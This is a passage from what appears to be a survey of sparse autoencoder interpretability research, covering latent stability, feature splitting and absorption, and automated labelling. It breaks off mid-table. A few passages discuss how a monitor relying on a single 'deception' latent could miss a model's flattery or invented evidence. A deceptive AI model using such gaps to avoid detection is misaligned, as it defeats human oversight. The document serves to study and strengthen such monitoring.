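In GPT-2, the stable share of latents rises with depth and the unstable share falls. In Gemma-2-2B, the unstable share also falls steadily, but the stable share dips in the middle layers. Pythia-160M shows no steady trend, and its results vary more erratically across layers with larger dictionaries. With 65,536 latents, the unstable share was 4.9 percent at layer 4, 46.8 percent at layer 7 and 11.4 percent at layer 10. Paulo and Belrose likewise found less overlap in the early layers, but also in the last one, with little change in between.

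This is almost the reverse of the trend in image classifiers retrained from different seeds, where the earliest layers agree best. The two results do not conflict, because retraining only the SAE gives both runs identical activations at every depth, so differences cannot build up from layer to layer as they do between retrained networks. Agreement then depends on how clearly the activations at one layer support a particular division into latents, and in GPT-2 they do so more clearly at layer 10 than at layer 4. If early layers contain more latents for word fragments, the labels and the trend with depth may have the same cause, but Gerasimov and colleagues labelled latents only at layer 7.

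### The region that unstable latents share

Although GPT-2's unstable latents do not recur individually across SAEs, the region they span together does. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the directions of unstable latents effectively occupy about 450 to 500 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, depending on the cut-off, compared with about 620 for an equally large set of stable latents. The main directions of the region spanned by one SAE's unstable latents accounted for another SAE's unstable latents nearly as well as that other SAE's own main directions did. A classifier trained to recognise unstable latents from their directions in one SAE worked almost as well on others.

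The researchers tested whether a shared region alone could produce such instability by building artificial activations of 32 numbers each from 100 known features. Eighty of these features had their own directions, while the other 20 lay in a single plane. Each activation was the sum of eight features. The researchers then trained SAEs on this data with different seeds. The 80 features reappeared almost every time. The 20 in the plane had a reappearance probability of only about 0.25, although the plane itself matched across SAEs much better than chance.

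A shared region is therefore enough to produce instability, but Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim that it explains every unstable latent in a real network. A region of 450 dimensions is much less restrictive than a plane, and we learn little about what a latent means from knowing that it lies inside one.

This finding only partly fits the earlier argument about curved concepts. That argument predicted the pattern for abstract concepts in language models, but in GPT-2 the latents that show it are mostly for spelling.

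### Rare latents and the problem of frequency

The unstable latents in GPT-2 also fire less often than the stable ones, on an average of 0.18 percent of tokens compared with 0.44 percent. Latents for word fragments may fail to reappear after retraining because few words contain the fragment, not because spelling is a low-level property. Gerasimov and colleagues did not compare the labels of stable and unstable latents that fire equally often, so their results cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

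This matters for safety research because many of the abstract features researchers look for are rare. For example, ordinary text contains far more reflexive pronouns than descriptions of a model deceiving its developers. If stability depends on frequency, a latent for deception could be as unstable as one for "Tro".

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence that frequency does matter, in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*. They matched the latents of two SAEs trained on Pythia-160M and grouped the pairs by how often they fired. Pairs that fired at most 2.4 times per million tokens had an average cosine similarity of 0.514. The average rose with each more frequent group, reaching 0.964 for pairs that fired more than 26,700 times per million.

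Experiments with artificial data suggest why. Song and colleagues made some groups of features more common than others and gave the SAE far fewer latents than there were features. The number of latents a group received grew roughly as its frequency to the power of 1.34, so a group ten times as common received about 22 times as many latents. Rare groups received too few for the SAE to recover their features reliably.

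In their summary of the wider evidence, Barez and colleagues say that frequent and semantically clear features tend to be stable, while rare or context-specific ones vary. Many abstract features are context-specific, so this summary gives less reason to think they are stable than the GPT-2 labels do.

#### Crowding predicts stability better

But firing frequency poorly predicts whether an individual latent will recur. Paulo and Belrose found that the most frequent latents usually recurred in every SAE and the rarest usually recurred in none, but many latents without a counterpart fired more often than latents that all the SAEs shared.

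Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether properties of a single SAE predict which of its latents will recur. They trained SAEs on Pythia-70M from three seeds and calculated six statistics for each latent, including how often it fires and its *crowding*, the average cosine similarity between its decoder vector and those of its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary.

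Lim and colleagues scored each statistic by how often it ranks a randomly chosen stable latent above a randomly chosen unstable one, so guessing scores 0.5. Frequency scored 0.610 and crowding 0.816. Adding frequency to crowding raised the score only to 0.818, and all six statistics together reached 0.869. Crowding separated stable from unstable latents about equally well among rare and frequent latents. In GPT-2, crowding scored 0.698, while frequency was no better than guessing. These results are compatible with the difference in average firing rates that Gerasimov and colleagues found, since a few very frequent latents can raise an average. They don't cover the rarest latents, because Lim and colleagues excluded those that fired fewer than 100 times in 1.31 million tokens.

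Latents in crowded parts of the dictionary were more stable. Lim and colleagues had expected the opposite, because crowding should give the SAE more freedom to choose among directions. A latent in a crowded region could pass the 0.7 threshold by matching the wrong neighbour, so the researchers compared when the matched latents fired. The typical correlation between a stable latent and its match was 0.90, compared with at most 0.03 for the second-best match. In the most crowded regions, the correlation with the best match rose to 0.95. When they rotated one dictionary at random, which preserves crowding but destroys any real correspondence, crowding no longer predicted stability.

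These results weaken the argument that abstract features are unstable because related concepts have similar directions. Lim and colleagues suggest that crowded regions contain important concepts that are given many latents in every run. They did not examine what the crowded latents mean, so it is unknown whether these tend to be abstract. The networks were small, and every run used the data in the same order, which probably makes latents easier to match. It is also unclear how crowding relates to the shared region in GPT-2, because a region can have fewer dimensions without its latents being close neighbours.

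### Making dictionaries more stable

If instability comes from the SAE's training, a different design might reduce it. Part of the problem may be the widely used TopK rule, which keeps only the k largest strengths. These are some of the designs that Gerasimov and colleagues compared on layer 7 of GPT-2:

| SAE type | Latents firing per token | Variation explained | Unstable latents | Stable latents |
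|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a penalty on firing | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |

ReLU, the older design, gives by far the most stable latents but reconstructs the activations least accurately. JumpReLU, in which each latent learns its own threshold for firing, is more stable than TopK at nearly the same accuracy, so a more stable design isn't always much less accurate. Latents are also more stable when fewer can fire at once. In Lim and colleagues' experiments on Pythia-70M, the share of stable latents fell from 64 percent to 3.4 percent when the number allowed to fire at once rose from 64 to 256.

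Song and colleagues found TopK more stable than standard ReLU, whereas Paulo and Belrose, and later Gerasimov and colleagues, found ReLU more stable. Song and colleagues measured stability as the average cosine, ignoring sign, over the best one-to-one matching of latents. On Pythia-160M, TopK scored about 0.80, among the highest of seven designs, and ReLU scored lower. Both comparisons that favored ReLU used GPT-2, so the network may explain part of the disagreement. The treatment of latents that almost never fire may also contribute, because Song and colleagues' ReLU SAEs had many of them, which lowered the average.

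When a latent's direction is stable across training runs, its label tends to be stable too. Song and colleagues had a language model rate the similarity of matched latents' labels from 1 to 10. Pairs with a cosine similarity below 0.113 averaged 1.7, and pairs above 0.58 averaged 8.3. Song and colleagues recommend reporting consistency for every new SAE design, but warn that this could lead researchers to neglect important but rare features.

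#### Archetypal SAEs

Thomas Fel and colleagues proposed a more direct remedy in 2025. In their archetypal SAE, the decoder cannot choose its directions freely. It has to build each one as a weighted average of fixed points in the activation space:

d = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wᵣcᵣ

The points c₁ to cᵣ are the centres of clusters in the data, and the weights are non-negative and sum to 1. A relaxed version allows small departures from this average. Because the dictionary has to stay close to the data, different runs should produce similar directions, and Fel and colleagues reported that they did.

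In *Ablating Archetypes*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) traced this result to the runs' starting points. Every archetypal SAE started with the same cluster centres as its dictionary, so two runs agreed perfectly before training. The ordinary SAEs in the comparison started from different random directions. Brzozowski and Chung therefore distinguish *stability*, agreement at the end of training, from *stabilisation*, convergence from different starting points. Only stabilisation is evidence that the data favour one dictionary.

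They tested this by training archetypal SAEs from different random starts on Pythia-160M. The average distance between two dictionaries (1 minus the cosine of each latent with its closest counterpart) fell from about 0.88 to 0.35 over 50 million tokens. For ordinary TopK SAEs it fell to 0.17, so the archetypal constraint slowed convergence. They also trained ordinary SAEs with the cluster centres as a shared start. After one-to-one matching, the average distance was 0.112 for these SAEs, 0.170 for archetypal SAEs and 0.200 for ordinary SAEs with random starts.

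Brzozowski and Chung also found a flaw in the measurement. Activations often lie far from zero in roughly the same direction, so any two cluster centres seem similar when compared by angle. In Pythia-160M, the average cosine between centres dropped from 0.362 to 0.002 after they subtracted the mean activation. They tried only one set of training choices, on one layer of one language model and on pictures of rabbits, so the constraint might still help elsewhere. But a shared start is not evidence for the features it preserves, because it would make a deception latent reappear in every run even if the data supported several other divisions equally well.

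#### Pooling latents and penalising weights

Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and initialised a new SAE with the 16,384 latents that had the highest reappearance probabilities. After brief further training, the new SAE reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary one and had far fewer unstable latents. The further training made some latents less stable again, which suggests that unstable directions help somewhat with reconstruction. The method needs several complete training runs, and it increases stability by leaving out latents that don't recur, so it will probably remove an abstract feature that is rare and appears in only one run.

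Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, added a penalty on large weights. In Pythia-70M, this raised the share of active latents that recurred across three seeds from under 2 percent to about 35 percent. But about 90 percent of the latents collapsed to zero, leaving 1,699 of 16,384 in the main example. They suspect that an SAE with a small dictionary from the start would do about as well. The smaller number of active latents explains part of the gain, but the number of recurring latents also rose, from at most about 330 (2 percent of 16,384) to about 590 (35 percent of 1,699).

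### Whether matched latents do the same thing

Two latents can have similar directions but fire on different inputs, and then removing one will not have the same effect as removing the other. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested this in DINOv2 and SigLIP, two networks that turn images into lists of numbers. For each latent, the test has three steps:

1. Subtract the latent's contribution from every part of the image at one layer, run the later layers, and record the change in the output.
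2. Do the same with the matched latent from an SAE trained from another seed.
3. Divide the squared distance between the two changes by the squared size of the first change.

A pair passes if the result is at most 0.25, which means that the difference between the two changes is at most half as large as the first change. Li tested 2,560 matched pairs in each of three settings:

| Setting | Latents per SAE | Pairs with both cosines above 0.7 | Pairs that pass |
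|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 512 | 304 (12%) |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 1,338 | 1,057 (41%) |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 2,016 | 1,790 (70%) |

No pair passed when Li shuffled the matches among trained latents or matched trained latents with ones whose directions had stayed random. Every pair that passed had decoder and encoder cosines both above 0.7, but at layer 6 of DINOv2, 208 of the 512 pairs above that threshold failed.

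A cheaper comparison at the edited layer helps to explain these failures. The relative difference between what two latents add there is

1 + r² − 2rcρ

where c is their decoder cosine, ρ measures how closely their strengths agree from one part of an image to another, and r is the ratio of their overall strengths. Suppose that two latents fire in perfect proportion, so that ρ is 1, but have a decoder cosine of only 0.7. Even with the most favourable ratio, r = 0.7, the result is 1 + 0.49 − 0.98 = 0.51, twice the limit of 0.25. The usual threshold for a match therefore accepts latents that add quite different things to the activations. By predicting that a pair passes whenever this number is at most 0.25, Li misjudged only 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting.

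Even with dictionaries of the same size, more pairs passed at the deeper layer of DINOv2. In a preliminary experiment with 6,144 latents at layer 11, 41 percent passed, compared with 12 percent at layer 6. This agrees with the trend across GPT-2's layers, but the SAEs at layer 6 also had far more latents active at once, which by itself tends to reduce overlap, and an edit at layer 6 has to pass through more of the network. Li also asked whether latents that pass the test keep the same name in the other SAE, but the available object annotations covered too few latents to tell.

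## Changing the size of the dictionary

Researchers choose the number of latents in an SAE's dictionary before training, and this number affects both which latents appear and how broad they are. A small dictionary might have one latent for mathematics where a larger one has separate latents for algebra and geometry. This matters for abstract features because many broad concepts contain several levels of narrower ones, and a dictionary could divide them at any level.

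### Feature splitting

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) were the first to describe *feature splitting*, in which several narrower latents replace one broad latent as the dictionary grows. They trained SAEs of several sizes on a one-layer language model. With 512 latents, a single latent fired on base64, a way of writing data as letters, digits and a few symbols. With 4,096 latents, three fired on base64 and together seemed to cover the same strings. With 16,384, many more did.

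One of the three latents fired mainly on letters, another on digits, and the third on strings that decode to readable text. The researchers noticed the third pattern because the latent responded strongly to a string that decodes to six spaces. The split between letters and digits also matters for prediction. The model's tokenizer merges neighbouring digits into one token, so a token made of digits is not followed by another, and the digit latent does much less than the letter latent to promote digits as the next token. The narrower latents therefore reflect distinctions that the model makes.

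Latents for technical writing split in a similar way. The smallest dictionary had a latent for "the" in mathematical prose, which raised the scores of general words such as "denominator" and "theorem". The largest had a latent for machine learning that raised the scores of "dataset" and "classifier", and another for abstract algebra that did the same for "quotient" and "subgroup". Latents at one size could both split and merge to form the latents at the next, so these refinements did not form a simple tree.

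Low-level features also split. Small dictionaries contained latents that seemed to fire on every instance of one token, such as a "P" at the start of a word. In larger dictionaries, Bricken and colleagues found many latents for "P" in different contexts. In this case, the narrower latents depend more on context than the broad one did.

They conjectured that a dictionary of unlimited size would return an ideal set of features, and that smaller dictionaries summarise that set. If so, the choice of size would matter little, because all dictionaries would describe the same features at different levels of detail.

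### Three colours and three shapes

A larger dictionary may instead move away from the ideal set, as a simple example shows. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, imagine a network that represents red, green and blue circles, squares and triangles. An SAE could use six latents, one for each colour and each shape, or nine, one for each combination. If the directions for "blue" and "square" are perpendicular and each has strength 1, a single latent halfway between them rebuilds a blue square exactly, with less total strength than two separate latents need, as on the turned plane described earlier.

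| | Separate colours and shapes | Combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Latents in the dictionary | 6 | 9 |
| Latents firing on each object | 2 | 1 |
| Total strength on each object | 2 | 1.41 |

The combined latents are sparser, whether the penalty counts active latents or adds up their strengths. A dictionary with six latents is too small to hold all nine combinations, but with nine latents, the sparsity penalty favours replacing the separate colour and shape latents with combined ones. Researchers call this feature composition.

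On the turned plane, the combined latent did better than separate ones because two features always occurred together. Here, colour and shape can be completely independent, and combined latents still do better because every possible pairing has its own latent. The number of combined latents grows quickly, since ten colours and ten shapes need 100 of them but only 20 separate latents. Combined latents also work perfectly only if colour and shape keep the same relative strength. If "blue" is sometimes strong while "square" is weak, no single direction can reproduce every blue square.

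### Stitching dictionaries together

Leask and colleagues call a set of units *canonical* if it is unique (there is no alternative set), complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller parts). The differences between SAEs trained from different seeds are already evidence against uniqueness. Leask and colleagues tested completeness and atomicity.

To test completeness, they trained eight SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and moved latents from larger dictionaries into smaller ones, which they call SAE stitching. They first compared each latent in the larger dictionary with its closest counterpart in the smaller one. A *novel* latent has a decoder cosine below 0.7 with this counterpart, and a *reconstruction* latent has a higher one. They then added the latents to the smaller SAE one at a time and measured the change in its reconstruction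 error. Bussmann and Leask, in *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, give these results for the dictionaries with 768 and 1,536 latents:

| | Novel latents | Reconstruction latents |
|---|---|---|
| Number in the larger dictionary | 657 | 879 |
| Lowered the error when added | 628 | 281 |
| Raised the error when added | 29 | 598 |

Adding all 657 novel latents reduced the error by almost 10 percent. One of them fires on "make sure". Its closest counterpart in the smaller dictionary, with a cosine of only 0.35, responds to words like "suggest" and "note". The smaller dictionary therefore leaves out some information altogether rather than describing it more broadly.

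Most reconstruction latents increased the smaller SAE's error when inserted, because it already represented the same information, which was then counted twice. Bussmann and Leask therefore removed the related latents from the smaller SAE before inserting the new ones. Most of these swaps raised the error somewhat but reduced the number of latents firing, so the larger SAE uses part of its extra capacity to represent information already in the smaller one more sparsely.

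Retraining alone does not explain the novel latents. When Leask and colleagues compared dictionaries of the same size, 94 percent of latents had a counterpart with a cosine similarity above 0.7, but only 57 percent of latents in the 1,536-latent dictionary had one in the 768-latent dictionary. The division between novel and familiar latents is less clear than the table suggests, however. In two dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B, added latents stopped helping at a cosine similarity of about 0.4, so the researchers lowered the threshold.

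### Latents made of other latents

Leask and colleagues tested whether latents are atomic by training a *meta-SAE*, an SAE whose training data are the latent directions of another SAE. They trained it on the 49,152 directions of one GPT-2 dictionary, with 2,304 meta-latents and an average of four active for each direction. The direction for "Einstein" broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. "Rugby" broke down into sport, sports leagues, Ireland and words starting with R. The direction of a latent with a clear abstract label can thus partly reflect spelling.

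The meta-SAE explained 55.47 percent of the variation among the directions, so much of what distinguishes the latents remained unexplained. For 1,000 latents, the researchers gave a language model the descriptions of the active meta-latents and asked it to pick the original latent from five candidates. It picked correctly 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. The test was fairly easy because the four wrong candidates were random latents, and knowing the general subject would often be enough to rule them out.

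The meta-latents also resembled the latents of ordinary SAEs of about the same size. When Leask and colleagues replaced each meta-latent's direction with the most similar direction from such an SAE, reconstruction became only slightly worse. Many latents in a large dictionary are therefore at least partly combinations of latents from a small one, as in the example of colours and shapes.

The meta-latents may not be atomic either, because a meta-SAE with a different size or a different limit on active latents might break "Einstein" down differently. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist, and they recommend trying several dictionary sizes to see which suits the task.

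### Feature absorption

*Feature absorption* is harder to notice than a complete split because the broad latent survives but stops firing in some cases where a more specific latent fires instead. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) identified the problem in *A is for Absorption*, using a task with unambiguous answers, naming the first letter of a word. They prompted Gemma-2-2B with examples of the task and recorded its activations on the word to be spelled. For each letter, they trained a probe on the activations and selected the SAE latent whose direction was closest to the probe's. They repeated this for public SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents across the model's layers.

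No SAE's latents identified first letters as well as the probes did. One latent at layer 3 seemed to mean "starts with S" and fired on most such words, but on "short" a latent for that specific word fired instead. The second latent's direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe's, about a fifth of the first latent's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it added roughly as much of the "starts with S" direction as the first latent would have.

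Deleting this latent's contribution made the model much less likely to answer "S". When Chanin and colleagues deleted only the part of the contribution that didn't point along the probe's direction, there was no significant effect. So the model was still using the fact that "short" starts with S, but that fact was now in a different latent of the dictionary.

#### Why the general latent loses cases

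The word "short" always starts with S, so its latent can include the "starts with S" direction without ever being wrong. A "starts with S" latent could not include the "short" direction in the same way, because most words that start with S are not "short".

Chanin and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data in which a general feature was present in 25 percent of activations and a specific one in 5 percent, always together with the general one. Both had strength 1 and their directions were perpendicular. If each feature has its own latent, the average total strength is

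0.20 × 1 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.30

If the specific latent's direction is the sum of both features, the general latent can stay silent whenever the specific one fires:

0.20 × 1 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.25

Reconstruction is perfect either way, so the sparsity penalty favours absorption. If every direction must have length 1, the combined latent has to fire with strength 1.41 and the average is 0.27, which is still lower. The SAE that Chanin and colleagues trained on this data did absorb the general feature. When they changed the data so that 5 percent of the specific feature's occurrences lacked the general one, absorption was only partial, and the general latent fired with strength 0.67 instead of 1 on activations with both features.

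In this example, the general latent keeps the correct decoder direction, and only the encoder changes. Its decoder would have a cosine similarity of 1 with that of a latent that has no gaps, so the usual test of whether a latent recurs can miss absorption entirely.

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) treats absorption as a kind of splitting in which one category is "none of the others". For example, no word can be both "short" and "starts with S but is not 'short'". Such mutually exclusive features are stable under the SAE's training objective, but a feature nested inside another is not. "Stable" here means that training does not push the SAE away from the solution, not that the same latents recur in another run.

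#### How often it happens

Chanin and colleagues counted a word as absorbed if it met three conditions:

- All the main latents for its first letter stayed silent, although the probe identified the letter correctly.
- Another latent pointed at least slightly in the probe's direction.
- Deleting that latent affected the model's answer much more than deleting any other.

The absorption rate is the number of such words divided by the number that the probe classified correctly. According to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), the mean rate reached about 0.35 and was higher for larger and sparser dictionaries. This is probably an underestimate, because the test leaves out words for which absorption is spread across several latents or the main latent still fires weakly. Absorption also appeared in every SAE that Chanin and colleagues trained on two other small language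 models.

The rate showed no obvious pattern across the first 18 layers of Gemma-2-2B. The test fails in later layers because attention has already moved the letter to the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. The lack of a trend is weak evidence about abstract features, because the test used first-letter features at every layer.

#### Changing the sparsity

Adjusting the sparsity does not remove the problem. When few latents fired on each token, the letter latents were rarely wrong but missed many words. They caught more words when many latents fired, but also fired on words with other first letters. The best balance was about 25 to 50 active latents per token in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second. No single setting was best for every letter, because rare ones such as Z did best in the sparsest SAEs.

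A strong enough penalty can even erase the specific features and keep the general one. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, consider a family such as apple, banana and pear, whose directions share a common "fruit" component. Suppose that k members are active at once, each with an additional component of its own of size α, and that these components are perpendicular. If every active latent costs λ, using one latent per member costs kλ and leaves no error. Using only the shared direction costs λ and leaves an error of kα². The shared direction is therefore cheaper when

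λ > α² × k / (k − 1)

With three active members and α = 1, the switch comes at λ = 1.5. In all 30 settings that Zhang and colleagues tested on artificial data, it occurred within 15 percent of the predicted value. They also call this absorption, but its effect is the opposite of that in the first-letter task. So whether a dictionary loses the broad concept or the narrow ones depends partly on a number that the researcher sets.

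### Dictionaries with several levels

If the training objective causes these gaps, a different objective might close them. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs that contain smaller dictionaries inside larger ones, like Russian nesting dolls. For Gemma-2-2B, the nested dictionaries consisted of the first 2,048, 6,144, 14,336 and 30,720 latents and the full set of 65,536. Each of them has to reconstruct the activation without help from the latents outside it, and the loss adds up all five errors:

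L = ‖h − ĥ₁‖² + ‖h − ĥ₂‖² + … + ‖h − ĥ₅‖²

Suppose the latent for "starts with S" is among the first 2,048 and the one for "short" is not. If the general latent did not fire on "short", the smallest dictionary would reconstruct that word badly. Training therefore favors keeping the general latent active on "short", even though the full dictionary could reconstruct the word without it.

The results below are for an average of 40 active latents per token. The comparison is with BatchTopK, a version of TopK that keeps the largest strengths across a whole batch of tokens.

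| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate for first letters | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed for each letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variation explained | 72% | 70% |

The 0.49 may not be comparable with the earlier maximum of 0.35. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) explains that a later version of the test measures how much each latent contributes to the probe's direction instead of deleting latents. But the difference between the two designs in the table is large, and the Matryoshka SAE loses little reconstruction accuracy, though it took about 50 percent longer to train.

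Bussmann and colleagues also give an example based on meaning. In a small model trained on children's stories, an SAE with 300 latents had one for female words, including "she", "girl" and the names "Lily" and "Sue". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily" or "Sue", each of which had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had a specific latent for each name and a general one that still fired on both.

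Nested training can therefore restore general latents, but how finely it divides concepts still depends partly on the dictionary sizes researchers choose. A general feature too rare to be included in the smaller dictionaries, as deception may be, would get less protection. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that the method does not guarantee that the same useful latents will reappear in another run or at another sparsity.

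#### Ordered latents

Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, used nested dictionaries of every length, so that each latent was the last in one of them. Training averages the error over all these lengths, which gives each latent a definite place in the order. On artificial data with 100 known features, some much more common than others, the average cosine similarity between learned and true directions was 0.81 with this method, compared with 0.48 for an ordinary SAE and about 0.5 for Matryoshka SAEs.

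On real activations from Gemma-2-2B, ordered SAEs with 4,096 latents agreed better across seeds on the order of their latents than a Matryoshka SAE did (a rank correlation of almost 0.8 versus about 0.5). Their earliest latents also recurred more reliably, but later ones recurred less, and average recurrence over the whole dictionary was lower than for the Matryoshka designs. Ordering thus seems to make the most prominent latents more stable and the rest less stable. A latent that recurs more reliably may still have gaps in when it fires, because an absorbed latent can keep its direction.

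Another proposal, *C²R* (2026), attributes splitting and absorption to sparsity objectives that treat each activation separately. It adds a training term that encourages consistency across examples, and reports less of both without worse reconstruction.

### Whether the broad concept is missing

If a large dictionary has no latent for "medicine", the network may still have the concept, because splitting and absorption can spread its content over narrower latents. The latent for "short" is the clearest case, since the deletion tests showed that the model still used the information that the general latent had missed.

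Bussmann and Leask describe a similar case of splitting. The GPT-2 dictionary with 768 latents had one latent for weekdays, while the dictionary with 49,152 had separate latents for Monday, Tuesday and so on. The weekday latent's direction was close to the average of the single-day latents' directions, so it could be approximately recovered from them.

A comparison that looks for one partner per latent can easily overlook this. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, analyse a latent that splits into several with the same direction, each firing on a different part of the original inputs. If one of them takes over a share s of the original latent's energy (its average squared strength), the similarity between their firing patterns is

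√s

If an old latent splits into four new ones with equal shares of its energy, each new latent has a similarity of only √0.25 = 0.5 to the old one. A one-to-one comparison of firing patterns with a threshold of 0.7 would find no match, although the four latents together reproduce the old one exactly. Suvorikova and colleagues instead use optimal transport, which can divide one latent's energy among several partners, and it assigns a quarter to each. In a complete dictionary the result would be less clear, because other latents compete for the same shares.

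But recovering a broad direction does not prove that the network uses it. Any set of directions has an average, so one could construct a "medicine" direction from latents for diseases and drugs even if the network treated these as unrelated. The deletion tests gave evidence that the network uses the first-letter directions, but averaging the weekday latents gives no such evidence for a weekday direction. A dictionary can also be too small to contain a feature, as the novel latents show. A broad latent could therefore be missing because the dictionary is too small, because it has split the concept into narrower latents, or because the network does not represent the concept.

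### General features and abstract features

The best measurements of absorption concern spelling. "Starts with S" is a general feature because it applies to many words, but it does not depend on meaning or wide context, so it is not abstract. In a standard example of splitting, separate latents for commas, periods and question marks replace a single latent for punctuation marks, which is also general but not abstract. This evidence shows that general features lose cases to more specific ones, but it does not show that abstract features lose cases to low-level ones.

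Abstract features are more vulnerable the more general they are, and many that matter for safety are general. Deception, for example, includes flattery, false excuses and invented evidence. If a dictionary has a latent for each, its general deception latent might not activate on any of them, and someone monitoring only that latent would miss them. Chanin and colleagues give deceptive behaviour as an example of where such gaps would matter, but did not test it.

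Neither they, nor Leask and colleagues, nor Bussmann and colleagues compared rates of splitting or absorption between abstract and low-level features. The closest evidence comes from tests of how well a single latent can identify a known property. Leask and colleagues ran such tests on GPT-2 dictionaries of different sizes, using eight data sets, including ones for the sentiment of Amazon reviews and the language of a text. The effect of dictionary size on accuracy varied from one data set to another, whereas accuracy should have fallen as the dictionary grew if larger dictionaries generally broke up abstract concepts.

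Bussmann and colleagues ran a similar test on 35 tasks that covered professions, sentiment, language, code and news. On average, the best single latent from a Matryoshka SAE did better than the best from an ordinary BatchTopK SAE at every level of sparsity. Nested training therefore seems to help with abstract properties as well as spelling, although this test cannot distinguish a latent that did poorly because some of its cases were absorbed from one that was a poor match for other reasons.

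## Testing the verbal labels given to features

A latent can recur in every retrained dictionary and still be mislabeled. A language model guesses the label from a small sample of texts, and comparing directions across dictionaries does not test that guess. Labels for abstract features are also harder to check, because a label such as "reasoning" predicts that the latent will fire on texts that may have no words in common.

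### How a language model writes and scores a label

*Neuronpedia*, a public catalogue of latents, and most research projects label latents using some version of the same procedure. In the version that *SAEBench* (2025) describes, researchers run web text through the network and collect the passages on which a latent fires most strongly, plus others sampled with a probability that depends on how strongly it fires. They mark the tokens on which the latent fires, and a language model writes a short description of what the passages have in common.

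To test the label, another language model, the judge, reads it with new, unmarked passages and predicts which of them activate the latent. The score for this *detection* test is the share of correct predictions. SAEBench uses two of the passages that activate the latent most strongly, two chosen by activation strength and ten random ones. Few random passages activate any given latent, so a judge that always answered "no" would score about 10/14, or 0.71. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) uses ten passages that activate the latent and ten that do not, so guessing scores 0.5 on average. If the label is "medical text" and the judge accepts nine of the active passages and two of the inactive ones, the score is (9 + 8) / 20 = 0.85.

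Two other tests work at the level of tokens. In *fuzzing*, the judge decides whether the marked tokens in a passage are the ones the latent fires on. In *simulation*, the judge predicts how strongly the latent fires on each token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and actual strengths.

Labels that are too broad can still score well on detection. The label "cooking" could do well for a latent that fires only on the word "oven", because few random passages mention cooking. Writing new texts to fit the label is a harder test. *SAEExplainer* (2026) gives two examples of Neuronpedia labels that failed it. One described instructions for web development, but texts written to match it did not activate the latent, which responded to code in the programming language Dart. The other was "third-person singular verbs", but the latent responded to the word "Hates" in film titles.

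The choice of example passages contributes to such errors. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that labels score significantly better when the labelling model sees passages from the whole range of firing strengths, not just the strongest. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, predictions that a latent would fire were right 85 percent of the time but covered only 64 percent of the cases where it fired. The labels mostly described the strongest examples, which often came from one or a few languages.

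### Labels for networks that have learned nothing

A good score does not show that the network learned the feature. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. They labelled 100 latents from each SAE and scored the labels by fuzzing. In many settings, especially in the larger models, the scores for random networks were close to those for trained ones.

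As a control, Heap and colleagues replaced each token's initial list of numbers with new random noise every time the token occurred. The scores fell to about chance. This suggests that the labels for random networks succeed because even a random network gives a word similar activations each time it occurs. An SAE can use that regularity to form latents that respond to single words, and such latents are easy to describe.

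Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens. In trained networks the spread increased with depth, as expected if later layers contain more abstract features. In random networks it tended to be lower and did not increase with depth. Training had therefore added latents that respond to more than one or two words. However, label scores differed little between trained and random networks, so an average label score could stay the same even if every abstract feature disappeared.

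Scores also show no consistent trend with layer depth across studies. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* reports lower scores in the earliest layers of Gemma-2-9B than in later ones, whereas later layers were harder to explain in an evaluation called FADE.

### Changing the labelling model or the sample of texts

van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, labelled and scored the same latents repeatedly, changing one part of the procedure at a time. They used about 250 latents from Pythia-160M and a similar number from Apertus-8B, a larger open model. Their main measure of reliability was the intraclass correlation,

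ICC = B / (B + W)

where B is the variance in scores between latents and W is the variance in one latent's score from run to run. If B is 0.03 and W is 0.01, the ICC is 0.75, which usually counts as good. At 0, a single run reveals nothing about which latents have the better labels. These are the results for detection, the most reliable of the four tests they tried:

| What changes | Pythia-160M | Apertus-8B |
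|---|---|---|
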